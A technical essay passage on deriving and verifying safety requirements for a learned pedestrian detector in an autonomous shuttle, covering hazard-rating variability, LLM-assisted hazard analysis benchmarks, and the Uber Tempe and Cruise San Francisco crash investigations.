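This reaches the limit at *p* = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. The size of the test set comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much a measured rate is likely to differ from the true one: *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Pai chooses a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a chance δ of 0.001 that the difference exceeds it. The test set then needs at least 26,393 independent images.

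The chain is less inevitable than the formulas make it look, because Pai chose the six-image rule and the values 0.1, one half and 0.001. An earlier study of the same braking system chose a five-image rule and a miss rate of 0.19. Pai's formula would allow a miss rate of about 0.177 under that rule.

Pai also concedes that successive images of one sign are not independent, and concludes that engineers may use the formula to set the requirement but not to verify it. Pai defends the derived limits as a tolerable worst case because random errors lie between perfect and hopeless behaviour. This defence fails for the per-image limit, because a detector that misses every image of one sign in ten would meet that limit while overlooking 500 times as many signs as the safety objective allows. Pai's top-level requirement would still exclude that detector, but engineers would need about 15,000 complete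 approaches without a failure to verify that requirement.

For the shuttle's rule of five frames in ten, the same formula gives an allowable miss rate of about 6 per cent of frames with a person in them. This is a reasonable working target for the people training the model, but it has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues built a comparable chain for underwater and ground robots from HAZOP and fault trees. They think it is too early to expect definitive answers on how to break system targets down for learned components.

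### What an average score leaves out

The usual score for missed objects is recall, the share of the people in the test images that the detector finds. It counts a person 100 m away the same as one 10 m away. For example, the detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built for a driving simulator, missed 4,255 of 202,712 pedestrians in the final test images, a recall of 97.9 per cent. Of the missed pedestrians, 4,045 were more than 80 m away, further than the car travels in four seconds at its top speed of 70 km/h. Only 165 were within 50 m.

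In this case the average made the detector look worse than it was, but an average can also hide a danger. SMIRK's detector found only 84 per cent of people who were partly outside the picture, as happens when someone walks into view close to the car. Such people appeared in about half a per cent of the pedestrian images, so a detector that missed all of them and no one else would still have a recall of about 99.5 per cent.

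False alarms are also hard to count. Borg and colleagues accept a detection only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together. A box that is too small counts as a false alarm, even though it contains part of a real person and braking would be right. They found that newcomers to the project struggled with this and needed training.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, call such scores a partial and indirect evaluation of the true risk. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) add that it is often unclear how developers should choose target values that would demonstrate safety. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Lab Manager, contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent that satisfies machine learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ expected of safety-critical systems. These figures are not directly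 comparable without a derivation like Pai's, because one is a share of images and the other is a rate of dangerous failures.

The shuttle's engineers would do better to count encounters, and to consider only the stretch between 25 m and 16 m, where a detection still prevents the collision. They would also set a separate limit for each condition, so that good results on dry afternoons can't offset poor results in low sun. Some newer research goes in this direction. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a component's performance according to the situation, and *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) is about whether performance targets for a laser-scanner detector apply across triggering conditions.

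### What the data must contain

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. Developers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, then turn these into requirements on the model and then on the data. They then train the model, verify it, and test it inside the complete system. The images used for verification must not have influenced training. Each of the six stages ends with a written argument, and the method produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

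Borg and colleagues sort their data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the shuttle, relevant images are those taken from the height of its own camera. Accurate labelling needs a rule for how to label the woman wheeling her bicycle. Balanced data include enough people in wheelchairs for the test to show whether the detector misses them.

The derivation cannot establish that the data are complete. The operational design domain (ODD) and the hazard analysis supply a list of conditions, such as low sun and wet roads at night, but engineers have no formula for how many examples to include of pedestrians in dark coats against dark hedges. If they stage 300 crossings in low sun and the detector finds everyone, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one person in 100 in that condition. To show with the same confidence that it meets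 the requirement of one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 such crossings without a miss.

| Step | Shuttle's requirement | Derived from | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Find people from 25 m | Speed, braking, frame rate | Whom the goal covers |
| Misses per encounter | At most 1 in 100,000 | Injury target, encounters per hour | The target, the scanner's contribution |
| Misses per frame | At most 6% | The binomial formula | The five-in-ten rule, independence of errors |
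| Conditions | Separate limits for low sun, rain and darkness | The ODD, known triggering conditions | Which conditions get their own limit |
| Data | 300 staged crossings per condition | The confidence calculation | Accepting evidence a thousand times too weak |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the same subject for series-production road vehicles. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or hardware faults in AI elements, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Its August 2024 draft has sections on deriving safety requirements and on designing metrics and thresholds, and a separate clause on data.

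The specification has developers repeatedly analyse the model's errors, form a hypothesis about the cause, take a measure to address it and test again. A team that derived its requirements, collected the images, trained the detector and compared its score with the target only once could find that it needed a better detector, but would not know what caused the errors.

Suppose most of the shuttle's misses come from the eastbound stretch in the morning. The engineers suspect glare, fit a lens hood and repeat the crossings. If the misses continue, glare was probably the wrong explanation, and they might look at the dark hedge along that stretch. If they retrain the model with new images, they also have to repeat the other tests. The cycle can produce a data requirement, such as more images of people in front of hedges, that nobody could have derived from the safety goal.

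After several rounds of this cycle, the engineers have adapted the detector to the images they keep testing it on, so a good score on those images is weaker evidence that it will work on new ones. They need fresh verification images for the final test. The cycle also can't correct an error that never shows up in the test data.

Neither document is quite settled. ISO moved its specification to the "to be revised" stage on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition is still the published one. The 2021 York guidance was version 1. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) have since published the method in a journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, using an object detector for automated driving as the example. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York still presents the method in six stages.

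### A complete chain: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS together with ISO 21448 and published everything, including the software and 185 GB of simulated images. In a hazard analysis workshop, they identified two hazards: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes without reason. Their one system requirement was that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this they derived a requirement that the detector identify every pedestrian whom the radar places less than four seconds from a collision.

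They then set numerical limits. Within 50 m, for example, the detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. The data must include images of people at all distances from 10 to 100 m, moving at up to 15 km/h and partly hidden. The bounding boxes may be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. A matrix links each data requirement to the model requirements it supports.

A reader can follow the links from hazard to image, but Borg and colleagues did not derive the numerical limits from a tolerable rate of injuries. They took the required accuracy of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection, and checked in simulation that the limits were workable. One requirement limits misses over five successive frames, which is closer to the safety goal than any score for single images, but they mark it in the matrix as unrelated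 to the data.

The results show the effect of setting limits without such a basis. To stop the car from braking for cones and boxes, the team added a second network that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Measured on the final test images | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
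| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The second network fixed the false alarms but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. The component still passed because the limit of 7 per cent was so loose. For frame sequences, the written requirement allows 1 per cent to be bad, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results. They conclude that the component meets all its requirements. Outsiders can discover that neither version meets the requirements as written only because Borg and colleagues published the whole case. The detector alone raises too many false alarms, and the combination of the two networks has too many bad sequences.

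A wrong rejection is worse than the percentages suggest, because once the second network has rejected an object, the system ignores it in all later frames. A single mistake can therefore hide a person for the rest of the approach. This did not happen in the 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians that the team ran on the complete SMIRK system. The car braked at the first opportunity every time, but it still hit two people who started 15 and 20 m ahead, one of them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. As with the person behind the van, the detector worked correctly in both cases.

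All of this took place in clear daylight on a rural road with at most one pedestrian. The 202,712 pedestrian images in the final test show only three simulated figures in 1,848 scripted movements, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would.

### What a recall of 99.5 per cent supports

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI-based systems. Such uncertainty can undermine even a good score on a large test set. Suppose the target is a recall of 98 per cent, and the shuttle's detector finds the person in 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5 per cent. If chance were the only source of error, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the recall is above 99.4 per cent. But some labels may be wrong, and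 the test images may not represent the road. Even a small allowance for these doubts can push the lower confidence bound below the target.

Subjective logic, a form of probability that separates ignorance from evidence, shows how a small doubt can have this effect. It divides a weight of 1 between belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* passes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies this to a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The uncertainty is only 0.0008, and the paper then adds more to account for doubts about data quality.

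With 40,000 tests, the uncertainty is 0.00005. Suppose the engineers shift 1.5 per cent of the weight to uncertainty to account for doubts about the labels and the choice of images. If they count uncertain weight as half passes and half failures, the estimate becomes 0.985 × 0.995 + 0.015 × 0.5, which is 98.76 per cent. They would have an uncertainty of 0.015 after only about 130 tests, so the lower 95 per cent bound drops to about 97 per cent.

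The claim that recall is at least 98 per cent may still be true, and the best estimate supports it, but the engineers can't assert it with the confidence they promised. More tests of the same kind won't help, because even a perfect score on unlimited tests would leave the bound at 97.8 per cent as long as the doubt remains. They have to check the labels, find more representative images or make a weaker claim. Fraunhofer's *machine learning metrics as indicator for ai safety*, which explains Herd and Burton's method, gives a similar example in which a measured recall of 98 per cent falls to a conservative 96, and to about 95 after allowing for how well the model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy.

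The weak point is that the size of the doubt is a guess. If the shuttle's engineers assumed 0.5 per cent doubt instead of 1.5, their lower bound would be 98.4 per cent and they could keep their claim. Giving every uncertain case an even chance of failure is also pessimistic for a detector that passes nearly all its tests, and some of the 200 failures may be labelling mistakes. The engineers can measure the labelling errors by having a second team relabel a random thousand images. Representativeness is harder to measure, because they would have to compare the test images with a street they have not yet driven in every season.

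## How far the result depends on who does the analysis

A second team can relabel a thousand images and count how often it disagrees with the first. The shuttle's engineers could check their hazard analysis the same way, by giving the description of the vehicle to another competent team. That team might find different hazards or rate the same ones differently. If a team misses a hazard, nobody writes a safety goal for it. If a team rates a hazard too low, the developers work on its safety goal less rigorously. Few researchers have run this kind of test, and those who did mostly compared ratings.

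### Finding the same hazards

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) uses the term repeatability to mean that different analysts reach the same results with the same method on the same system. It describes how to measure this but leaves the experiment to others. It identifies the diagram of who commands what as a likely source of variation in STPA. If one team includes the shuttle's remote operator in its diagram and another doesn't, only the first will ask what happens when the operator restarts the shuttle too early.

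The available evidence comes from related tasks. When analysts later repeated their own STPA, their results agreed only weakly to moderately with their earlier ones. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, report 360 comparisons of analyses by 30 experts, who used three methods to explain accidents. Agreement was again weak to moderate, though significantly better for a method related to STPA than for the other two. These experts knew what had gone wrong. Analysts who have to imagine an accident have less information, so they may well agree less.

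The choice of method also affects the result. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students looked for the safety requirements of a piece of software using fault trees, FMEA or STPA. STPA was the most effective and took the longest, so a team could end up with a shorter list simply because it was short of time.

Analysts who produce different lists may each have found real hazards. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individual analysts did poorly with another method, but that pooling their work improved the results significantly. When experts looked again at the "false alarms", they judged some to be credible risks. A team that deletes every hazard only one member thought of may therefore delete real ones. In *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk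 Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016) sensibly had their eight participants, master's students who also worked in the car industry, analyse an electronic steering lock alone before discussing their results in groups.

### Rating the same hazards

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, tested the ratings directly. Twelve practitioners, eight of them functional safety specialists, formed three groups and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The events closely resemble those in the shuttle's two rows. In each of four rounds, each group had 25 minutes to agree on severity, exposure and controllability. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds and handed out rules for rating severity and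 controllability before the third.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, while the third thought it needed no special safety measures. All three had rated the severity S3, so the difference came entirely from exposure and controllability. Controllability was bound to be hard to rate for a pod without a driver. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, exposure varied more than either of the other ratings.

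The groups disagreed even in the last round, where all three arrived at ASIL A. Two rated the severity of unnecessary braking S1 and one rated it S2. To reach the same ASIL, the group that chose S2 must have chosen a lower class than the others for exposure or controllability.

Better rules might bring the ratings closer together without making them right. Under the printed rules, if a pod can brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g and is less than 6 m and less than a second from an obstacle, the event is C2 below 11 km/h but C1 between 11 and 16 km/h, so the faster pod counts as easier to control. The organisers had asked participants not to question the rules, so groups that applied them perfectly would have agreed on an implausible answer.

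The participants blamed the variation on differences in experience, training and culture, and the groups had also made different assumptions about the pod. The shuttle's engineers can address the assumptions by writing them down. A team that pictures seated passengers will rate hard braking lower than one that pictures people standing in the aisle, and a reviewer can quickly resolve the difference if each team has recorded what it assumed. The influence of cost is harder to deal with. Khastgir and colleagues observe that the industry always prefers lower levels because they make development cheaper, and if two teams share this preference, a reviewer can't detect it from the fact that they agree.

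With twelve people and three groups, the experiment can show that experts disagree widely but not how often they do so in practice. The participants also had less information and time than they would in a real project. Khastgir and colleagues considered a second independent team impractical for car makers because of the time and staff it would need. Language models appeal partly because they can produce a second analysis with less of both.

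### Nine language models and 3,000 cases

The 2026 benchmark *SAFARI* draws on 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial HARA workshops. In every case the vehicle produces unrequested drive force, but the road, the weather, the speeds, who is nearby and whether a driver is in the vehicle vary. *SAFARI* tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 test cases, with three solved examples provided for each answer. Each model was tested once with a plain request and once with an instruction to reason step by step.

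The models first had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another language model marked their answers against the engineers' versions, and its marks correlated closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. With the plain request, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for reproducing the chain of events that leads to harm.

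Missing context explains many of these low scores. In one example, the engineers described a car driving down a sloping street and hitting a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model's description had a straight street and left out the distance. The printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for a detail it never received.

The second task was to rate severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL through the lookup table. *SAFARI* measures success with the macro-F1 score. For each level, precision *p* is the share of events assigned to that level that belong there, and recall *r* is the share of events belonging there that are assigned to it. The level's F1 score is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average over all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

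Suppose that 80 of 100 events are QM, ten are A, six are B and four are C. A tool that rates every event QM is right in 80 per cent of cases. Its F1 score is 0.89 for QM and zero for the other three levels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.22. This low score is appropriate because the tool misses every event that needs special measures.

GPT-5.5 with the plain request achieved the best ASIL macro-F1 in the benchmark, 0.261, and assigned the right level in 41.5 per cent of cases. A short program with fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and instruction. On controllability it beat 13 of them, although its rules could only return C0 or C2.

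Step-by-step reasoning helped the models estimate how quickly a system must respond to a fault, but it also made them wrongly rate many more ASIL A to C events as QM. The share of these events rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent overall, and from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent at ASIL C, the highest level in the data.

For at least four of the models, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but lowered macro-F1, a decline that a company looking only at accuracy could easily miss. One would expect this pattern if a model chose a common level such as QM more often.

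Models also rated some risks too high. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h and a person is crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers rated the event C1 because the driver had room to react, which gave ASIL B. The model chose C3, which gave ASIL D. C3 would have been the better rating for the driverless shuttle, so copying ratings from ordinary cars can be very misleading.

### How much the scores prove

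*SAFARI* covers only one malfunction and no learned function, such as a detector that could miss a person in low sun, so the scores may not carry over to the shuttle hazards that are hardest to rate. Stronger models have appeared since, so 0.261 is not necessarily the limit of what a language model can do.

The reference answers are another limitation. Two trained engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. Khastgir's groups appear to have agreed much less, but they started with an empty form, whereas these reviewers had practised on the same definitions and were checking existing analyses. Two new teams starting from scratch might agree far less often than the reviewers did.

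*SAFARI* doesn't report how engineers would score if they rated the cases afresh, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of a competent human team. Some of their apparent errors may be defensible under different assumptions. But it would be hard to defend rating four in ten of the ASIL C events QM that way, because a QM rating removes the special measures altogether.

### Other tests and an untested proposal

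Earlier comparisons were smaller. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) put 78 questions about unsafe commands in three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3. The answers contained some useful and correct text in 64 per cent of cases and something incorrect in 59 per cent. As the heater became more complicated, the share of answers with errors rose from 3 of 6 to 29 of 44. The two reviewers agreed closely on which words were useful or wrong, but only after they had discussed their verdicts. The model is so old that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

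Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, compared two groups of four engineers who analysed an automatic emergency brake. The group with a generative AI tool took 20 hours and the other group took 100. They report that the tool's group covered 100 per cent of the hazards and the other group 80 per cent, but they don't explain what complete list they measured this against. If they used the longer of the two groups' own lists, the tool's group would have scored 100 per cent automatically.

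An engineer also reviewed and edited the tool's output at every step, so the comparison is between engineers with and without the tool. Abbaspour and colleagues report no independent check of the ratings. Their table rates a missed obstacle ASIL D, which requires C3, even though the car has a driver who can brake. One of the resulting safety goals is to detect all obstacles in the car's path, but no developer could show that a learned detector meets this goal.

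The result may depend on how people and the model divide the work. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) tried three arrangements for an STPA of an emergency brake: a single request for the whole analysis, a series of inputs from the experts, and a dialogue between the experts and the model.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models carry out STPA on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe commands listed per system ranged from 45 to 183 depending on the model, a fourfold difference. When four of the models repeated the work with different random seeds, their counts mostly varied by no more than 12 per cent, so the length of the list depended much more on the choice of model than on the seed.

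A fixed program made every model consider all four types of unsafe command for each command in its diagram, so the difference must come from the diagrams the models drew and from how many entries they marked as not applicable. Human analysts seem to have the same difficulty with the diagram.

Even counting agreement proved difficult. An early version of the tool showed no agreement between two models' analyses because they used different names for the same controllers. Tetteh and colleagues then matched items by shared words, but matching by meaning raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone comparing the work of two human teams must also decide whether "brakes late" and "does not brake in time" are one hazard or two.

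Khatun and colleagues propose two concepts for a more specialised use of machine learning. In the first, engineers describe hazardous events from the vehicle's functions and situations, and a learned model combines these with HAZOP guide words to form accident scenarios. In the second, a model first sorts recorded and simulated events into groups. In both, a neural network then assigns severity, exposure and controllability, and a fixed rule determines the ASIL from these ratings. Khatun and colleagues trained no model and report no test, and they want people to check the models' results.

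*SAFARI* shows that the fixed rule offers little protection, because it turns a wrong controllability rating into a wrong ASIL without warning. A network trained for the task might do better than a general-purpose model given three examples. But Khatun and colleagues suggest training it on accident databases, which contain few cases where somebody braked in time, so it would have little basis for judging how often people avert the harm.

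### Where a language model helps

The strongest reason to use these tools is that engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever the design changes. When the shuttle's engineers add a rule for heavy rain, they have to go through every guide word again, and a tired team may skip the entries that seemed harmless last time. A model can work through every guide word overnight. It can also suggest hazards from fields that nobody on the team knows.

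Mistakes in such a list usually do little harm, because an engineer can reject an irrelevant hazard in a few minutes. A serious hazard wrongly rated QM, however, loses its safety measures. It therefore makes sense to let a model add hazards but not to let it lower a rating without an engineer's written reason. This division also fits the results in *SAFARI*, where the models were much better at naming who could be hurt than at rating the risk.

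However, checking 183 unsafe commands at three minutes each takes about nine hours. Because the text is fluent, reviewers may be tempted to approve the last hundred without reading them closely, much as the shuttle's remote operator might approve a restart after 200 uneventful ones. Tetteh and colleagues list other faults of such tools, including references to standards that don't exist, requirements too vague to test, and missing records of which prompt produced which result.

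Automatic checks reduce some of the faults in a model's hazard analysis by looking for vague wording and unverified standards. They block the finished report until an engineer corrects the errors or records a reason for overriding them. The checks can catch a requirement that lacks a number, but not a hazard that is missing because the model left the remote operator out of its diagram. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, specific instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

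Pooling the lists from several models would help if the models missed different hazards. But models trained on much of the same text may miss the same ones, just as a camera and a laser scanner can both miss a person behind a hedge. Engineers who read the models' lists before writing their own may also overlook those hazards, so they would do better to write first and compare afterwards, as Beckers' participants did with one another.

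The shuttle adds a further difficulty because its detector, like a language model, is learned, and both depend on what was common in their training data. A man in a bear costume is rare in street photographs and probably also in published hazard analyses, so the language model may omit him for the same reason that the detector misses him. A bus driver who works the route during carnival would be more likely to mention him.

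## When the analysis has to be reopened after release

Once the shuttle carries passengers, the town starts to supply cases that nobody thought of in the workshop, and the shuttle and its surroundings also keep changing. Four kinds of change can make a finished analysis out of date, and each affects a different part of it. (The shuttle's examples and figures are illustrative.)

| Change | Example on the route | What the engineers have to redo |
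|---|---|---|
| New triggering condition | A new glass façade reflects the afternoon sun into the camera | How often this happens, and how often the detector then misses people |
| Changed surroundings | A primary school opens beside the road | Exposure and controllability, because small children react less predictably |
| Wider operational design domain (ODD) | The operator adds a road where other traffic drives at 50 km/h | The list of situations and all three ratings |
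| Retrained detector | The engineers add low-sun images and train again | Test results for every condition, including those that gave no trouble |

The hazards and safety goals usually remain valid. "Does not brake for a person in its path" stays on the list after the façade goes up, but the evidence that the hazard is under control may no longer hold. Widening the operational design domain (ODD) is more likely to add hazards, for instance if the new road has tram tracks on which the shuttle could stop.

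### Retraining compared with a code patch

An engineer who patches the braking software can look up which other functions use the changed line and test those for side effects. There is no such list after retraining the detector, because retraining can change its output for any input.

For example, the detector missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test images, mostly against a low sun. The engineers add low-sun images to the training data, retrain the detector and repeat the test.

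| Group | People | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against low sun | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| In wheelchairs, in other light | 40 | 2 | 14 |
| Everyone else | 9,460 | 48 | 46 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 110 |

The overall miss rate falls from 2 to 1.1 per cent, and low sun is much less of a problem. But the detector now misses 35 per cent of people in wheelchairs, up from 5 per cent. A team that didn't count wheelchair users separately would see misses outside low sun rise from 50 to 60, which could easily be chance.

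Comparing the old and new detectors person by person is more useful than comparing their totals. If the new detector finds 125 people whom the old one missed, and misses 35 whom the old one found, the total number of missed people falls by 90. The engineers should look at the images of those 35 people first.

They also have to check the safeguards again. They had estimated that the laser scanner catches 99 of every 100 people the camera misses, but that estimate was for the old detector. The new detector misses different people, and the scanner may be worse at finding them.

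A defect can be confined to a few software releases. In April 2023 the American robotaxi company Cruise recalled software that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles move. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 300 units and lists the affected releases by version number. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), an update fixed the problem and all affected vehicles had received it by 25 March. The company knew of only one collision caused by the defect. Cruise gave no cause for the defect on the form, so we can't tell from it whether retraining introduced the error or whether anyone had listed articulated vehicles as a risk.

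### Tempe: a known weakness

Accident investigators find out what a company knew beforehand, so their reports are a useful test of its hazard analysis. The test is limited because investigators look for the causes of one accident and seldom reconstruct how the company rated its hazards.

An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators met them during testing, and it used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. It could predict the crossing from the person's movement only while it consistently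 classified them as a pedestrian.

The automated driving system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid say it identified her 1.2 seconds before impact, but that is when it recognised an emergency, and it was labelling her a bicycle at the time.

The software also delayed the braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or very abruptly, the car held off braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the collision was unavoidable by the end of that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Like a higher confidence threshold in the shuttle's detector, this design reduced unnecessary hard braking but also made the car brake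 late for a real person.

The operator was supposed to make up for this. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time, so the event was controllable in theory, but only if the operator watched the road. Instead, the operator was streaming a video on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

Uber had evidence that this safeguard was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, infrequent checks of in-car video identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. During the same period, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the Volvo and Uber radars might interfere with each other.

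The record indicates that Uber knew about the hazard of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk but controlled it badly. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of inattentive operators, although Uber's ban on phones shows that it had given distraction some consideration. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. The record does not establish what severity or controllability rating Uber gave either hazard, if it gave one.

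Afterwards Uber changed the software so that it could predict crossings away from crosswalks, kept an object's movement history when its label changed, and braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, each car again had two operators, and a camera monitored the driver's attention. Uber also narrowed the operating conditions to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and lowered the maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

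In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the changes addressed the known case, but it's weak evidence of how the software would respond to other people crossing in other places. Uber also reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but that result applies only to speeds up to 25 mph.

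### San Francisco: the safe stop that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car's response to a collision depended partly on the point of impact. Just before the impact, the laser scanners detected little more than the woman's raised leg, so the car placed her at its side. It therefore registered a side collision and pulled over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop for a frontal one.

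A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. With a correct map, it might have stayed there despite misjudging the impact.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes a crash that happened without any fault, which illustrates why developers have to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The car dragged the woman while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The shuttle's plan to drive slowly to the next bus stop has the same weakness if the shuttle hasn't detected that someone is underneath.

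Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both left Cruise's wider safety processes out of their investigations, so their findings don't establish whether Cruise's hazard analysis included a car driving off with a person underneath, or how anyone had rated that hazard. Cruise had designed a separate response for frontal collisions, so it had evidently considered that a car should sometimes stay where it is.

Koopman cites staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track the woman through such an accident. They said this after the accident, so it isn't evidence of what the earlier analysis contained. Koopman advises that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

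Exponent and Koopman also disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, while Koopman argues that it had enough time. Both rely on the same figure, which is that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that point, so it would have needed to react instantly or anticipate the danger. Koopman's case is stronger on anticipation. Nearly five seconds before impact, the car's predicted paths for the woman and the other vehicle were already consistent with a collision between them, but its planning did not consider that possibility.

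Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023) generalized the accident to a triggering condition, a pedestrian lying low on the ground in the car's path. After about three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that had driven 200 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have 2 to 20 such collisions. A single shuttle covering 100,000 km a year would have one every 160 to 1,600 years, so its operator would almost certainly never discover the problem from its own records.

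The recall covered 950 units. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that a car with the update would have stayed stationary on 2 October. Koopman recommends a broader rule that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision and not move until it knows where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone under the car. In that incident, Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving.

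Two weeks after the accident, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The recall did not settle that question. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations.

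### What driving records can correct

Records from the road are a good way to correct exposure estimates. The shuttle's engineers had assumed that 1 per cent of the people it brakes for are standing against a low sun. Records from three months of service show that it braked for about 3,060 people, of whom 92, or 3 per cent, were standing against a low sun. The estimated harm rate for low sun therefore triples, from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although nobody has been hurt.

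Engineers can learn very little about the detector's miss rate from the same records. If it misses one person in 1,000 in low sun, there is a 91 per cent chance that it misses none of the 92. The detector also keeps no record of people it fails to detect. To find a miss, the engineers need another source, such as the laser scanner, a passenger's complaint or a better detector run on the recordings later.

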